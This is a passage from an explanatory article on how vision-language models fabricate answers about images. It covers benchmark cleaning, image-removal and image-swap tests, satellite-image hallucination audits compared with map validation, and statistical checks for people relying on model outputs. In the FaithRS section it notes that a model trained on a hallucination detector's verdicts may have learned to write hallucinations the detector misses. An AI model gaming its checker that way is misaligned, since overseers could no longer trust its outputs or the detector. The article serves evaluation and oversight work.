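| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but random guessing alone would have removed much of it. On a question with five options, a random guesser is wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guessers are all wrong 0.8³ = 51% of the time. Three random guessers would therefore have removed 49% of MicroVQA, and 58% of MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question. The share rises as more models are compared, and ten random guessers would remove 89% of a five-option benchmark.

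The overlap between the models' correct answers supports the same conclusion. If those answers had been independent on MicroVQA, about 1,042 × 0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679 = 219 questions would have remained, and 240 did. The three models were therefore mostly not answering the same easy questions correctly, and three other models would probably have removed quite different ones. The overlap was larger on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, where 514 and 428 questions remained compared with an expected 354 and 251, so more of those questions probably have text that gives away the answer to any capable model.

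The remaining questions have the opposite problem. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% (37 of 240) on the cleaned MicroVQA, while random guessing would average 20% (48). Guessing would produce a score this low only about one time in 20, and a model with the images should do better than guessing. The score is probably low because B-Clean kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly from the text alone. If the wording favours a wrong option, it may mislead the model again when the image is present. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

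So the cleaned benchmark is a biased sample of questions that need an image. It is also likely to contain a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys than the original, because a model that reasons well from the text will match a wrong key only by luck. If 5% of MicroVQA's keys (52 questions) were wrong and lucky matches removed 49% of those questions, the remaining 27 would make up 11% of the cleaned benchmark.

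The team also reports that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The two ended up about 5 questions apart on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. Asadi and colleagues caution that B-Clean may leave some compromised questions in place and that its scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even those comparisons call for caution, because B-Clean selects for questions with misleading text, which may mislead some models more than others.

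Repeated trials would remove far fewer questions because of lucky guesses. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, gives a model only the answer options, eight times in shuffled order, and rejects a question if the model is right at least five times. With four options, random guessing would reach five only 2.7% of the time. The model got 1,419 questions right all eight times, when luck would have produced fewer than one. The study also selects questions with one model and reports results for others, so that no model is scored on questions selected by its own mistakes.

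### Models that do receive an image

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, called the Stanford paper "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He saw it as support for Anh Totti Nguyen's earlier work on the weaknesses of vision-language models. The paper is damning about benchmarks, but it provides much less evidence about how models treat images they receive. A model that invents a crowd when given no photograph can still count a real crowd from the pixels. Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

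The paper's own results show that the models do use images. All three models answered 67–73% of the questions in the cleaned MMMU-Pro correctly with the images, after getting every one wrong without them. Guessing again would be expected to get only 25% right. The microscopy results are much weaker, so a model may rely on images in one field and hardly at all in another.

Models also fabricate when they have a real image, for example when they report the usual number of legs for an altered animal. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested older models, including Gemini 2.0, on real scans and found that they invented findings in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments (74.4%). The rate fell from 81.4% to 67.4% when the models also received clinical information about the patient. The information may have helped them interpret the scan, or it may have let them infer the diagnosis without the scan.

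Testing whether a model uses an image requires comparing its results with the right image, a wrong image and no image. *ECG Mirage* (2026) gave four open models patients' health records with the right ECG, another patient's ECG or none, and asked them to predict admission to intensive care and clinical deterioration. In predicting intensive care admission, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none. MedGemma 1.5 did better with the right ECG than with none, but no better than with another patient's, so its improvement is not good evidence that it read the recording. The right ECG gave no consistent advantage across models and tasks. However, an ECG may add little to a full health record for such predictions, so even a model that read it correctly might show only a small gain.

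Wrong images are also harder for models to detect than missing ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten open models with blank images and with real images that didn't fit the question. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases before training and 3–18% after. In every trained version, these errors were rarest with blank images and most common with wrong images from the same field as the question. The training also made models decline some questions that the image could answer. A model can achieve a low mirage rate by declining everything, so that rate means little without the rate at which the model declines answerable questions.

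*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a detector that checks whether an image fits the question. The paper calculates the mirage rate by dividing the number of unsuitable images that pass the check by the total number of test images, including the quarter that do fit. A system that answered everything would therefore have a mirage rate of 75%, and a reported rate of 15% would mean that 20% of the unsuitable images got through.

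### Comparing answers while the model is in use

The image-removal test can also run while a model is in use. O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MARCUS*, a companion to the Stanford study, built a system for interpreting ECGs, heart ultrasound and heart MRI. Three small models, one for each type of exam, answer the questions, and a coordinating program checks their answers. The code page, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes three steps:

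1. The program rephrases the question three times and compares the model's answers.
2. It asks the question again without the image. If the model gives a similar answer with similar confidence, the program flags it as a possible mirage.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the rephrased answers agree and how far the answers with and without the image differ. If the score is low, the system refuses to answer or adds a warning.

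The page reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, about 38% for GPT-5 and about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three rates are for questions about the heart, so they aren't comparable with the rates of over 60% for the 20 categories.

The comparison can flag correct answers. If a model tends to answer "normal rhythm" when it has no ECG, the check would also question that answer for a patient whose rhythm really is normal. This would happen most often where one answer is common, and there could be many needless warnings even if the mirage rate is low.

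A program that compares a model's answers with and without the image can also miss bad answers. Suppose a model reports 98 cars without an image of a car park and 60 with one. The model may have used the image, or it may just give a different number each time. Asking several times in each condition would show how much the answers vary on their own. Even if the image does affect the answer, the model may have responded to the presence of a car park and not to the number of cars. To test that, the program would need to substitute a photograph of a different car park, as *ECG Mirage* did with another patient's recording.

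## How hallucination audits compare with map validation

Removing or swapping an image shows whether an answer depends on it, but not which statements in the answer are wrong. To look for those statements in a hallucination audit, researchers give a model images and questions, then have people or other AI models check each answer for claims the image does not support. Three audits from 2026 used satellite and aerial images, so they can be compared directly with mapmakers' checks.

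### Three audits of answers about satellite images

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced RSHBench, a set of 371 image-question pairs. The paper defines a hallucination as any statement in a model's reasoning or answer that the image does not support. A wrong answer alone doesn't count. The models had to write out their reasoning, which three AI models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) then judged by majority vote.

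The judges also sorted hallucinations into seven types. Three are factual and cover unsupported claims about objects, their attributes or their spatial relations. The other four are logical and include invalid reasoning and assigning a building a function that the image cannot show.

The eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, hallucinated in 47–61% of their answers. The rate was 47% for GPT-4o, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% for Claude 3.7 and 61% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

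People also labelled 100 of the answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 95, Qwen3-Max on 75 and Gemini 3 Pro on 67. The published agreement statistics imply that people found hallucinations in either 61 or 39 of the answers. Gemini disagreed with them on 33 answers, but its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out, as with the marks in the car park. In either case, the number of answers it flagged differed from theirs by only three.

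The choice of judge can change the result. In a second version of the test, the judges also received close-ups of the relevant areas. Gemini then flagged 68% of the answers by GeoZero, a model built for satellite images, while Qwen3-Max flagged 47%. The team's remedy, RADAR, makes a model zoom in before it answers. It lowered GeoZero's rate by 11 points with GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max as the judge, but by only 2 points with Gemini.

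*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is larger, with 2,023 new or adapted questions. Some are deliberately misleading, such as asking where a ship is when there is none. The paper defines hallucinations as responses inconsistent with the image. Its five categories are the attributes of the image itself (such as whether it is in colour), the overall scene, and the existence, attributes and relations of objects.

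Experts scored 300 answers from each of seven older open models, giving 1 for an answer free of hallucinations, 0 for a clear hallucination and 0.5 if they could not tell. Average scores ranged from 36% for LHRS-Bot to 69% for mPLUG-Owl3.

The team also tried two automatic judges. Qwen-VL-Max, which received the correct answers, gave overall scores that differed from the experts' by 6% on average. A small checker trained from Qwen2-VL did not receive the answers, and its scores were off by 28%. Both figures compare total scores, so errors on individual answers can cancel out here too. For questions about relations between objects, Qwen-VL-Max's scores were off by 27%.

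Both automatic judges ranked Qwen2-VL first, while the experts ranked it third. The experts' top four models were within three points of each other, so the difference in ranking could be chance. But a judge from the same family as a model may share its mistakes and overrate it, just as a map looks too accurate when the reference labels share its errors.

Later in 2026, the RSHBench team studied faults in reasoning steps in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They had three judge models label about 43,000 answers using the same seven types, and trained a small detector on these labels. The detector agreed with the judges 89% of the time, but the study reports no check against human judgments.

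The team used the detector to train FaithRS, a model that revises its answers when the detector flags them. The detector flagged 80–90% of the smallest version's first answers to hard training questions. By the end of training, it flagged fewer than 10% of the final answers.

That figure is suspiciously low. The detector's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 13% of sound answers, so it should have flagged more than 10% even if no hallucinations remained. Perhaps the revised answers were easier to judge. But training rewarded FaithRS partly on the detector's verdicts, so it may also have learned to write hallucinations that the detector misses. Some of the improvement was real, because average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks rose by 3 to 12 points.

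### No separate score for counts or changes

None of the three audits has a category for numbers.

| Claim | RSHBench and FaithRS | RSHallu |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | Attribute | Object attribute |
| Size | Attribute | Object relation, when comparing objects |
| Position | Spatial relation | Object attribute or relation |
| Change over time | No category | No category |

An invented count and a wrong roof colour are therefore both attribute errors. In RSHallu, the experts' scores averaged 46% for object attributes and 65% for the existence of objects. Miscounting may explain the gap, but so may errors in colour and shape. FaithRS lists counts separately in its instructions for revising an answer, but not in its error types.

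A model with a low overall hallucination rate can also count poorly. GeoZero with RADAR had the lowest rate on RSHBench, 39%, but correctly answered only 20.5% of the counting questions in the satellite part of MME-RealWorld. Guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Some of its wrong answers may have been the option that gives no number, which other models often chose on that benchmark.

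The audits could not have found invented changes, because each question comes with a single image. Other audits have suitable categories. The *PhD* benchmark, which Chen and colleagues used for *GroundCount*, scores counting and position separately. *CounterVid* (2026) describes video-model tests that give separate scores for object counting, the order of events and changes between scenes.

A better set of categories still wouldn't separate fabrication from measurement error. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which programs mark the exact words in an answer that are hallucinated. The competition distinguishes "invention", something that is not in the image, from "mischaracterization", a wrong description of something that is. If a model's answer gives 60 cars for a car park with 40, the cars are visible, so the error would be a mischaracterization even if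 the number had no basis in the image, and if that baseless number happened to be 40, it would not count as an error.

### The two methods point by point

| | Map validation | The three audits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A pixel or small area with one label | An answer that may contain many claims |
| Sample | Random points from the mapped region | Questions chosen or written to cover certain skills or errors |
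| Rare events | Extra points, then weighting by area | No weighting by how common a case is |
| False alarms and misses | Separate rates | One combined rate |
| Reference labels | People who can't see the map's label | Mostly AI judges who see the answer |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval | A single figure |
| Correcting a total | Possible with the same sample | Not possible from the rate |

#### Unit of analysis

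In map validation, each pixel has one label, whereas a model's answer about an image can contain many claims. RSHBench counts an answer as hallucinated if any statement in it is unsupported, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each statement had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 23% of answers with five statements would contain a hallucination, compared with 54% of answers with fifteen. Answer length may explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, had almost the same rate as GPT-4o (48% and 47%). Marking individual claims, as in SHROOM-Visions, avoids this problem.

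#### Sampling

RSHBench has quotas for skills such as colour, quantity, position and distance. These quotas are a sensible way to find a model's weak points, but the resulting hallucination rate applies only to that mix of questions. An analyst who mainly asks for counts could see a much higher or lower rate.

Mapmakers treat such samples with caution. *Mapping smallholder cashew plantations to inform sustainable tree crop expansion in Benin* (2023) describes a team that already had field data on cashew plantations but did not use it directly to check their map, because it had not been collected to produce unbiased estimates. Instead, they drew 1,400 new points, with additional ones for land that had changed.

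#### Rare events

*Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 99% for its map, but 18% of the area mapped as tree crops was something else. Readers can see this error only because the study also reports user's accuracy. The team made no corrected area estimates for countries with few tree crops because the uncertainty was too large.

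Some hallucination tests instead make rare and common cases equally frequent. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions about how objects in photographs relate to each other, with equal numbers of true and false relationships. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 97% of the true ones and to about 54% of the false ones, as implied by its published precision. Of its "yes" answers, 64% were correct. If only one relationship in ten were true, the figure would be 17%.

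#### False alarms and misses

Wu and colleagues reported precision and recall separately, which shows that an audit can distinguish false alarms from misses. The three satellite audits each report a single headline rate of unsupported statements, which mostly measures false alarms. A model that describes 25 of 40 parked cars without giving a total makes no false statement, but a mapmaker would record the other 15 as omissions. Describing only ten cars could lower the model's hallucination rate.

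#### Quality of the reference labels

Map reviewers normally label a place without knowing what the map shows there, but the input to a judge model includes the answer it is grading, so a plausible description may bias the grade. Judge models are also VLMs, which count badly. Including the correct answer in the input helps with checking a model's final count, but not the other numbers in its reasoning.

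Mapmakers' labels have weaknesses too. Kerner and colleagues tested 11 public maps using only points on which all interpreters agreed. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the most ambiguous places, where maps are probably wrong most often.

#### Uncertainty

The three audits report their rates without confidence intervals, but the interval is easy to calculate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 49.1% on RSHBench's 371 questions, the margin is

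1.96 × √(0.491 × 0.509 / 371) = 0.051

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 54%. The rates of five of the other seven models fall inside it. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could reveal smaller differences.

A margin of five percentage points is respectable. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026) uses the same formula to plan a sample of about 384 points, but it plans that many for each of nine landscape types, while RSHBench has 371 questions in total. If RSHBench's eight skills had equal shares, each would have about 46 questions and a margin of about 14 percentage points.

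The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't include errors by the judges or bias from questions that aren't a random sample of those that matter.

#### Correcting a total

If a map overstates cropland loss, researchers can use a random reference sample to correct the total. A 49% hallucination rate doesn't allow a similar correction, because if a model reports 600 new buildings, readers can't tell from the rate how many of them exist or how many others the model missed.

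The hallucination rate itself can be corrected for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Write r for the share of answers the judge flags, s for the share of hallucinated answers it catches and f for the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. Then

true hallucination rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

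Suppose a judge flags 50% of answers, catches 90% of hallucinated ones and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. The true hallucination rate is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 43%.

People must label some of the answers to find s and f. If they label 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers, and the test has 371 questions, the margin around the 43% is about 13 points. Unlimited test questions would only narrow it to about 10 points, because s and f would still be uncertain.

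By the same formula, a weak judge makes models look alike because it multiplies every difference between them by s − f. RSHBench's check of Gemini 3 Pro against people implies a factor of about 0.32, so a real difference of 10 points would appear as about 3. This may be why RADAR seemed to help so little when Gemini was the judge.

### What audits catch that an error matrix cannot

An error matrix needs a fixed list of classes, which a written answer doesn't have. In one FaithRS example, three versions of the model all chose the correct location for a white building. But the largest version also described the dark open ground nearby as a storage area for coal or ore, which the image could not confirm. An accuracy score would count that answer as fully correct, even though an analyst studying the site might care more about the coal than about the building.

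Errors of this kind are not rare. During training, about 8–15% of the smallest version's first answers were correct but came with reasoning that the detector flagged. The training questions were chosen to be difficult, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

Checking the reasoning can also show where a wrong answer came from. In another example, the smallest version correctly described a highway as having no red cars, then chose the option for one red car. An error matrix would record only a false report of a car.

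Audits can also test how a model responds to a false premise, like RSHallu's question about a ship that isn't in the image. This test doesn't apply to a finished land-cover map, because its labels don't depend on a question.

### Two problems that maps do not have

A map's label for a field is fixed, but a VLM's answer can change with the wording of the prompt. In one RSHallu experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a warning that the question might contain false information. With Qwen-VL-Max as the judge, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 50% to 57%. It reached 61% when the model also had to describe the image in one sentence before answering. The images and questions were the same, so each score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

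*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether more pressure in the prompt makes a model give a definite answer when any such answer would be wrong. It uses 800 images, some of which show a clock-like display with no valid time to read.

A VLM can also make statements about an image without using it. A program that classifies satellite pixels has nothing to classify without them, so mapmakers never needed to test what happens when the image is removed. Hallucination audits don't test this either. They check whether the image supports a statement, and a statement can pass that check even if the model never used the image.

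### A test that joins both traditions

Suppose an agency wants to use a VLM to find new buildings in 10,000 pairs of satellite images. It could test the model by combining the mapmakers' sampling with the auditors' checks on text, as follows.

1. **Define the task.** The testers specify what counts as a new building and fix the model version and prompt. The model answers for all 10,000 pairs, giving the number and location of new buildings along with a written description.

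2. **Draw a random sample.** Suppose the model reports new buildings in 600 pairs. The testers draw 300 of these and 700 of the other 9,400. Two reviewers label each pair without seeing the model's answer.

3. **Estimate the errors and the total.** Suppose the reviewers find new buildings in 120 of the 300 flagged pairs and 7 of the 700 others. Only 40% of the alerts are real. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimate of 334 ± 77 pairs with new buildings, instead of the 600 the model reported. The model caught about 72% of them.

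4. **Check the written claims.** A program splits the descriptions of the sampled pairs into single claims and sorts them into counts, sizes, positions, changes and other statements. A judge model checks every claim, and people check a random sample of both the claims it flags and those it passes. The testers can then correct the hallucination rate for each kind of claim and give it a confidence interval.

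5. **Change the question and the image.** For some of the pairs, the testers repeat the question unchanged, reword it, remove the images and substitute images of another site. Rewording should change the answers no more than repetition does, while substituting images with a different number of new buildings should change the count.

The sample can correct counts as well as yes-or-no reports. Suppose a model reports an average of 12 vehicles per image across 10,000 images, and people count the vehicles in a random 400. If the model's counts are 1.5 too high on average, the corrected average is 10.5, or 105,000 vehicles in total. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 vehicles, the margin of error on that total is about 7,800 vehicles. The 400 human counts alone would give a margin of about 19,600 if the true counts have a standard deviation of 20.

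The model's counts are often wrong, but they help here because they tend to rise and fall with the true counts. If they were unrelated to the images, the model's errors would vary at least as much as the true counts, and using its counts would not narrow the margin of error. The calculation therefore also gives some evidence of whether the counts are fabricated.

This method is closely related to prediction-powered inference, which *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) applied to satellite maps. One example used about 68,000 map predictions and 500 true labels to estimate how US forest cover varies with elevation. The 95% confidence interval from the map alone missed the true value. Correcting the map estimate with the labels gave an interval that included the true value and was much narrower than the one from the labels alone. Across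 the paper's examples, adding the map predictions improved precision as much as having up to 17 times as many labels would have.

Human labelling would be the most expensive part of the test. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten hallucinated and ten sound answers at first, then more of whichever group adds more uncertainty. The reviewers' labels for the image pairs describe the ground, not the model's answers, so the agency can reuse them to test the next model. But it would have to repeat the human check of the judge, because the judge may be better or worse at catching a new model's mistakes.

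## Checks for people who must act on the number

A test on 10,000 image pairs can show how often a model errs, but not whether a particular building is damaged. How much that matters depends on how the agency uses the model's output. An analyst deciding where to look first can tolerate many false alarms. A statistician publishing a total needs to know the average size of the errors. A demolition crew needs to be right about each building it tears down.

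| Use of the number | What to check | Who checks | Before what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing attention | Every flagged place and a random sample of unflagged ones | The analyst who will report the finding | Before anyone reports a flagged site as changed or an unflagged one as unchanged |
| Publishing a total | A random sample of all the images | Trained reviewers who can't see the model's counts | Before publication |
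| Taking an action that cannot be undone | Every claim the action depends on | A qualified person who measures again from the original image | Before the action, with the power to stop it |

When analysts use a model only to choose which images to review, they catch its false alarms by opening each flagged image. They won't see the sites it missed, so someone also has to check a sample of the places it didn't flag.

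For a published total, errors on individual images matter less than the average error, which people can estimate and correct for. But an irreversible action depends on individual claims being right. Even if false and missed reports of damage cancel out in the total, a crew working from the model's list of damaged buildings would still demolish sound ones.

### Evidence for a single claim

A count needs a marked location for every counted object. An object detector or a program that the model writes can supply the marks, and a reviewer can check each one. A VLM can also write out coordinates, but these are generated text like the count and may not match any object in the image. Marks make it easy to find objects that were counted falsely, but they don't show which objects were missed, so the reviewer also has to search the unmarked parts of the image.

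A measurement needs a scale and a method. For a lesion's length, the record should include the image slice, the two end points, the pixel spacing and the formula. Suppose a lesion spans 18 pixels of 0.8 mm each, or 14.4 mm. If software halves the image's width and height before the model receives it, the lesion spans 9 pixels, and a model that still uses 0.8 mm will report 7.2 mm. A reviewer can trace that error only if the record includes the scale and the resizing.

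To check a reported change, a reader needs both images with their dates, aligned to each other, and a definition of what counts as a change. An image may also be fake. Google Earth let users generate synthetic satellite images until Google removed the feature a day after unveiling it, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

Before an action that can't be undone, someone should also take an independent measurement. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compared the point a model marked in an image with a second attempt, and treated disagreement as a sign of error. When GPT-6.1 made both attempts, this check caught only 4 of its 23 errors, mostly because the model chose the same wrong point again. When a different model made the second attempt, the check caught 14, even though the researchers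 had just picked the cheapest alternative.

Zooming in before marking the point improved both checks. A second attempt by the same model then caught 40–50% of the remaining errors, and a different model caught 68–78%, so even the better check missed at least a fifth. A different kind of method may share fewer of the model's mistakes. *Vision-Language Models (VLMs) in GeoAI Systems* describes a system in which a conventional clustering program finds possible changes on former industrial land and a VLM judges whether they are meaningful.

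The person who remeasures should not see the first measurement. The team should also decide in advance how far apart the two measurements must be before a third reader reviews the case, because people are tempted to explain away a disagreement once they have seen it.

### Computing the figures before writing the text

One way to produce this evidence is to calculate the numbers first and use a language model only to write the sentences. Parulekar and Ramiya, in *Segmentation-driven statistics-aware workflow for detailed scene description of UAV images*, presented such a pipeline at the 2026 congress of the International Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ISPRS). They tested it on aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen with pixels 9 cm wide. It works in four steps:

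1. A segmentation model labels each pixel as building, road or other hard surface, tree, car or low vegetation. If a person has already drawn a mask, the pipeline uses that instead.
2. A program calculates each class's share of the image and the dominant class in each quarter. It counts connected regions of buildings and vehicles, and finds the main colours of each class.
3. The program writes the results into a prompt, for example "Buildings: 42.8%; Trees: 23.4%".
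4. Mistral 7B, a language model that never receives the image, turns the list into a description. Its instructions tell it not to go beyond the figures supplied.

An analyst can therefore trace each number back to a mask. The separation also avoided a mistake that Florence-2, a small VLM, made when it received the images directly. Their false colours made vegetation look red, and Florence-2 wrote that the season was autumn.

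But errors in the mask carry through to the text, as Parulekar and Ramiya acknowledge. Even a perfect mask can give a wrong count, because two houses that touch form one connected region. Their evaluation doesn't show how often this happens, because it mainly counts the numbers, technical terms and position words in each description. The pipeline averaged 14 on the score for numerical detail and Florence-2 scored zero, but invented numbers raise that score as much as correct ones.

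The language model could also miscopy a figure. A simple program can catch this by comparing every number in the finished text with the list in the prompt. The record should state whether a person or a model drew the mask, because the two may have very different error rates.

### Automatic warnings

A model's stated confidence is the easiest warning to get, but it did not reliably flag wrong answers in *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), which tested six VLMs on 4,102 images, nearly all of them brain MRI slices. The models' average stated confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is certainty. Between 33% and 46% of all their answers were wrong but given with high confidence. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong, so choosing it would not have made this warning more useful.

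Signals inside the model work better. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to read a VLM's internal values before it writes anything and predict whether it will hallucinate. The study used 10,000 questions and eight open models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 decided which answers were hallucinations, and it agreed with human experts on 97% of a sample of 200.

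For seven of the eight models, the best warning caught 57–80% of hallucinations, and 49–57% of its alarms were correct. For the eighth, FastVLM, it caught 25%, and only 15% of its alarms were correct. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose each alarm threshold on the same questions they used to measure the results.

About 11% of the answers from one of the models, Gemma3-12B, contained a hallucination. In 1,000 such answers, the warning would flag about 134, of which 77 would contain hallucinations. The other 866 answers would still include about 31 hallucinations, an error rate of just under 4%. That is lower than 11%, but far from safe for a decision that can't be undone.

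The warning failed on questions about video and the order of events, where the models hallucinated most (47% of answers). It scored 0.456, while a score of 0.5 would mean it ranked hallucinated and sound answers no better than chance. Only 170 of the 10,000 questions were of this type, so the exact score is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to trust the warning for claims of change. Kogilathota and colleagues also grouped counts with colours and other attributes, so their results don't show how well the warning detects invented counts.

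For claims about position, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, compare a statement with its opposite. If a model answers that a ship is left of a pier, their program also asks whether the ship is right of the pier. For each question q it calculates

m(q) = log p(yes | q) − log p(no | q)

and, in the simplest case, the evidence for a "yes" answer is

evidence = m(left of) − m(right of)

If m is 2.0 for "left of" and 1.8 for "right of", the model favours "yes" for both, although they can't both be true. The evidence for "left of" is only the difference, 0.2, so the program would probably reject the answer.

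The researchers set the program to accept about 80% of answers. In a test on ordinary photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B had wrongly answered "yes" to 15% of the false statements whose answers the program accepted, and InternVL3.5-8B to 80%. Accepting answers based on the model's confidence instead gave 17% and 95%. The method handles only yes-or-no questions about relations such as "above" or "inside", so it can't check a distance. The researchers say it is not a safety certificate.

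Both methods need values from inside the model or the probabilities of its answers, which users of commercial models often can't get. Other programs check only the finished text. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, GPT-4 detected 82.7% of the errors that researchers had planted in 200 radiology reports, such as confusing left and right. But *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* notes that a test on text alone can't assess whether a report matches its image. A text checker may detect that a nodule measures 14 mm in one paragraph and 41 mm in another, but not that both figures are invented.

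Automatic warnings, including those from repeating the question without the image, help people decide what to check first. A number that triggers no warning still needs the check its use requires.

### Do human reviewers catch confident errors?

People often miss such errors when they see the model's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

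The radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

These figures may not carry over to everyday practice, because the AI was simulated, 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, and the task was to choose a category rather than check a count or a length. But other studies support the same conclusion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises research in which wrong computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found without help, and cites evidence that people rely more on automated advice when it is harder to check. A count of 60 cars is very hard to check without marks on the image, which is another reason to require them.

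A warning label may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to over-reliance and suggests showing a measure of the AI's confidence. Showing confidence could make the problem worse with a VLM that states 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

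AI advice can still improve results overall. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists working with the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed their conclusions in 128 of 500 cases, 104 times for the better and 24 for the worse. DeepSeek-R1 worked from written findings, so the study doesn't test whether radiologists notice when a model has misread an image. This is a strong result for a hospital deciding whether to use such a tool, but the 24 changes for the worse are a reason for a surgeon to check the individual case before operating.

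Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 11.0% of chest X-ray reports written by other radiologists and 12.3% of those written by the AI. In the test with planted errors, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior radiologists caught 80.0%. The planted errors were visible in the text, so errors that require a second look at the scan may be harder to catch.

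Reviewers should record their own count or measurement before they see the model's. An agency can also plant known fabrications in the material they review and see how many they catch. If they catch 40 of 50, they probably miss about a fifth of the model's own fabrications too.

### How much a run of clean checks proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no fabrication. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n clean checks give an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

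That 1% limit still allows up to 1,000 fabrications in 100,000 claims. It also assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every fabrication in the sample. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The most experienced mammogram readers overcame 46% of wrong suggestions, and if the reviewers catch fabrications at that rate, the limit rises to about 2.2%.

Published rates show which models such a test could rule out. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found hallucinations in 0.3% of reports by AIRead (4 of 1,425), 5.4% by MedGemma, 11.0% by Lingshu, 12.3% by MedVersa and 17.4% by MAIRA-2. A model with MedGemma's rate would almost certainly produce at least one hallucination in 300 reports, while a model with AIRead's rate would produce none about 43% of the time. A set of 300 reports without hallucinations can therefore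 distinguish these two models, but it can't show that either one never fabricates.

### Correcting a total

Random checks can correct a count of damaged buildings in the same way as they correct vehicle counts. Suppose a model counts 5,200 damaged buildings over 2,000 image tiles, an average of 2.6 per tile. People then check 100 random tiles and find an average of 0.6 fewer damaged buildings per tile than the model counted in the same tiles. The corrected average is 2.0, so the corrected total is 4,000.

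The margin of error depends on how much the difference between the two counts varies from tile to tile. If its standard deviation is 2, the margin for the average is

1.96 × 2 / √100 = 0.39 buildings per tile

Over 2,000 tiles, this comes to about 780. The agency can publish 4,000 ± 780, or 3,220 to 4,780. The model's figure of 5,200 lies outside this range, so the random choice of tiles is unlikely to explain the difference.

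This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Lu and colleagues applied to satellite maps. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate for N predictions and n checked cases as

corrected average = average of all N predictions − average of (prediction − true value) over the n checked cases

with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √( σ²_error / n + σ²_prediction / N )

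Here σ_error is the standard deviation of the model's errors and σ_prediction is that of its predictions. The second term applies when the N cases are a sample from a larger set. In the example, the model counted every tile in the area, so the second term does not apply.

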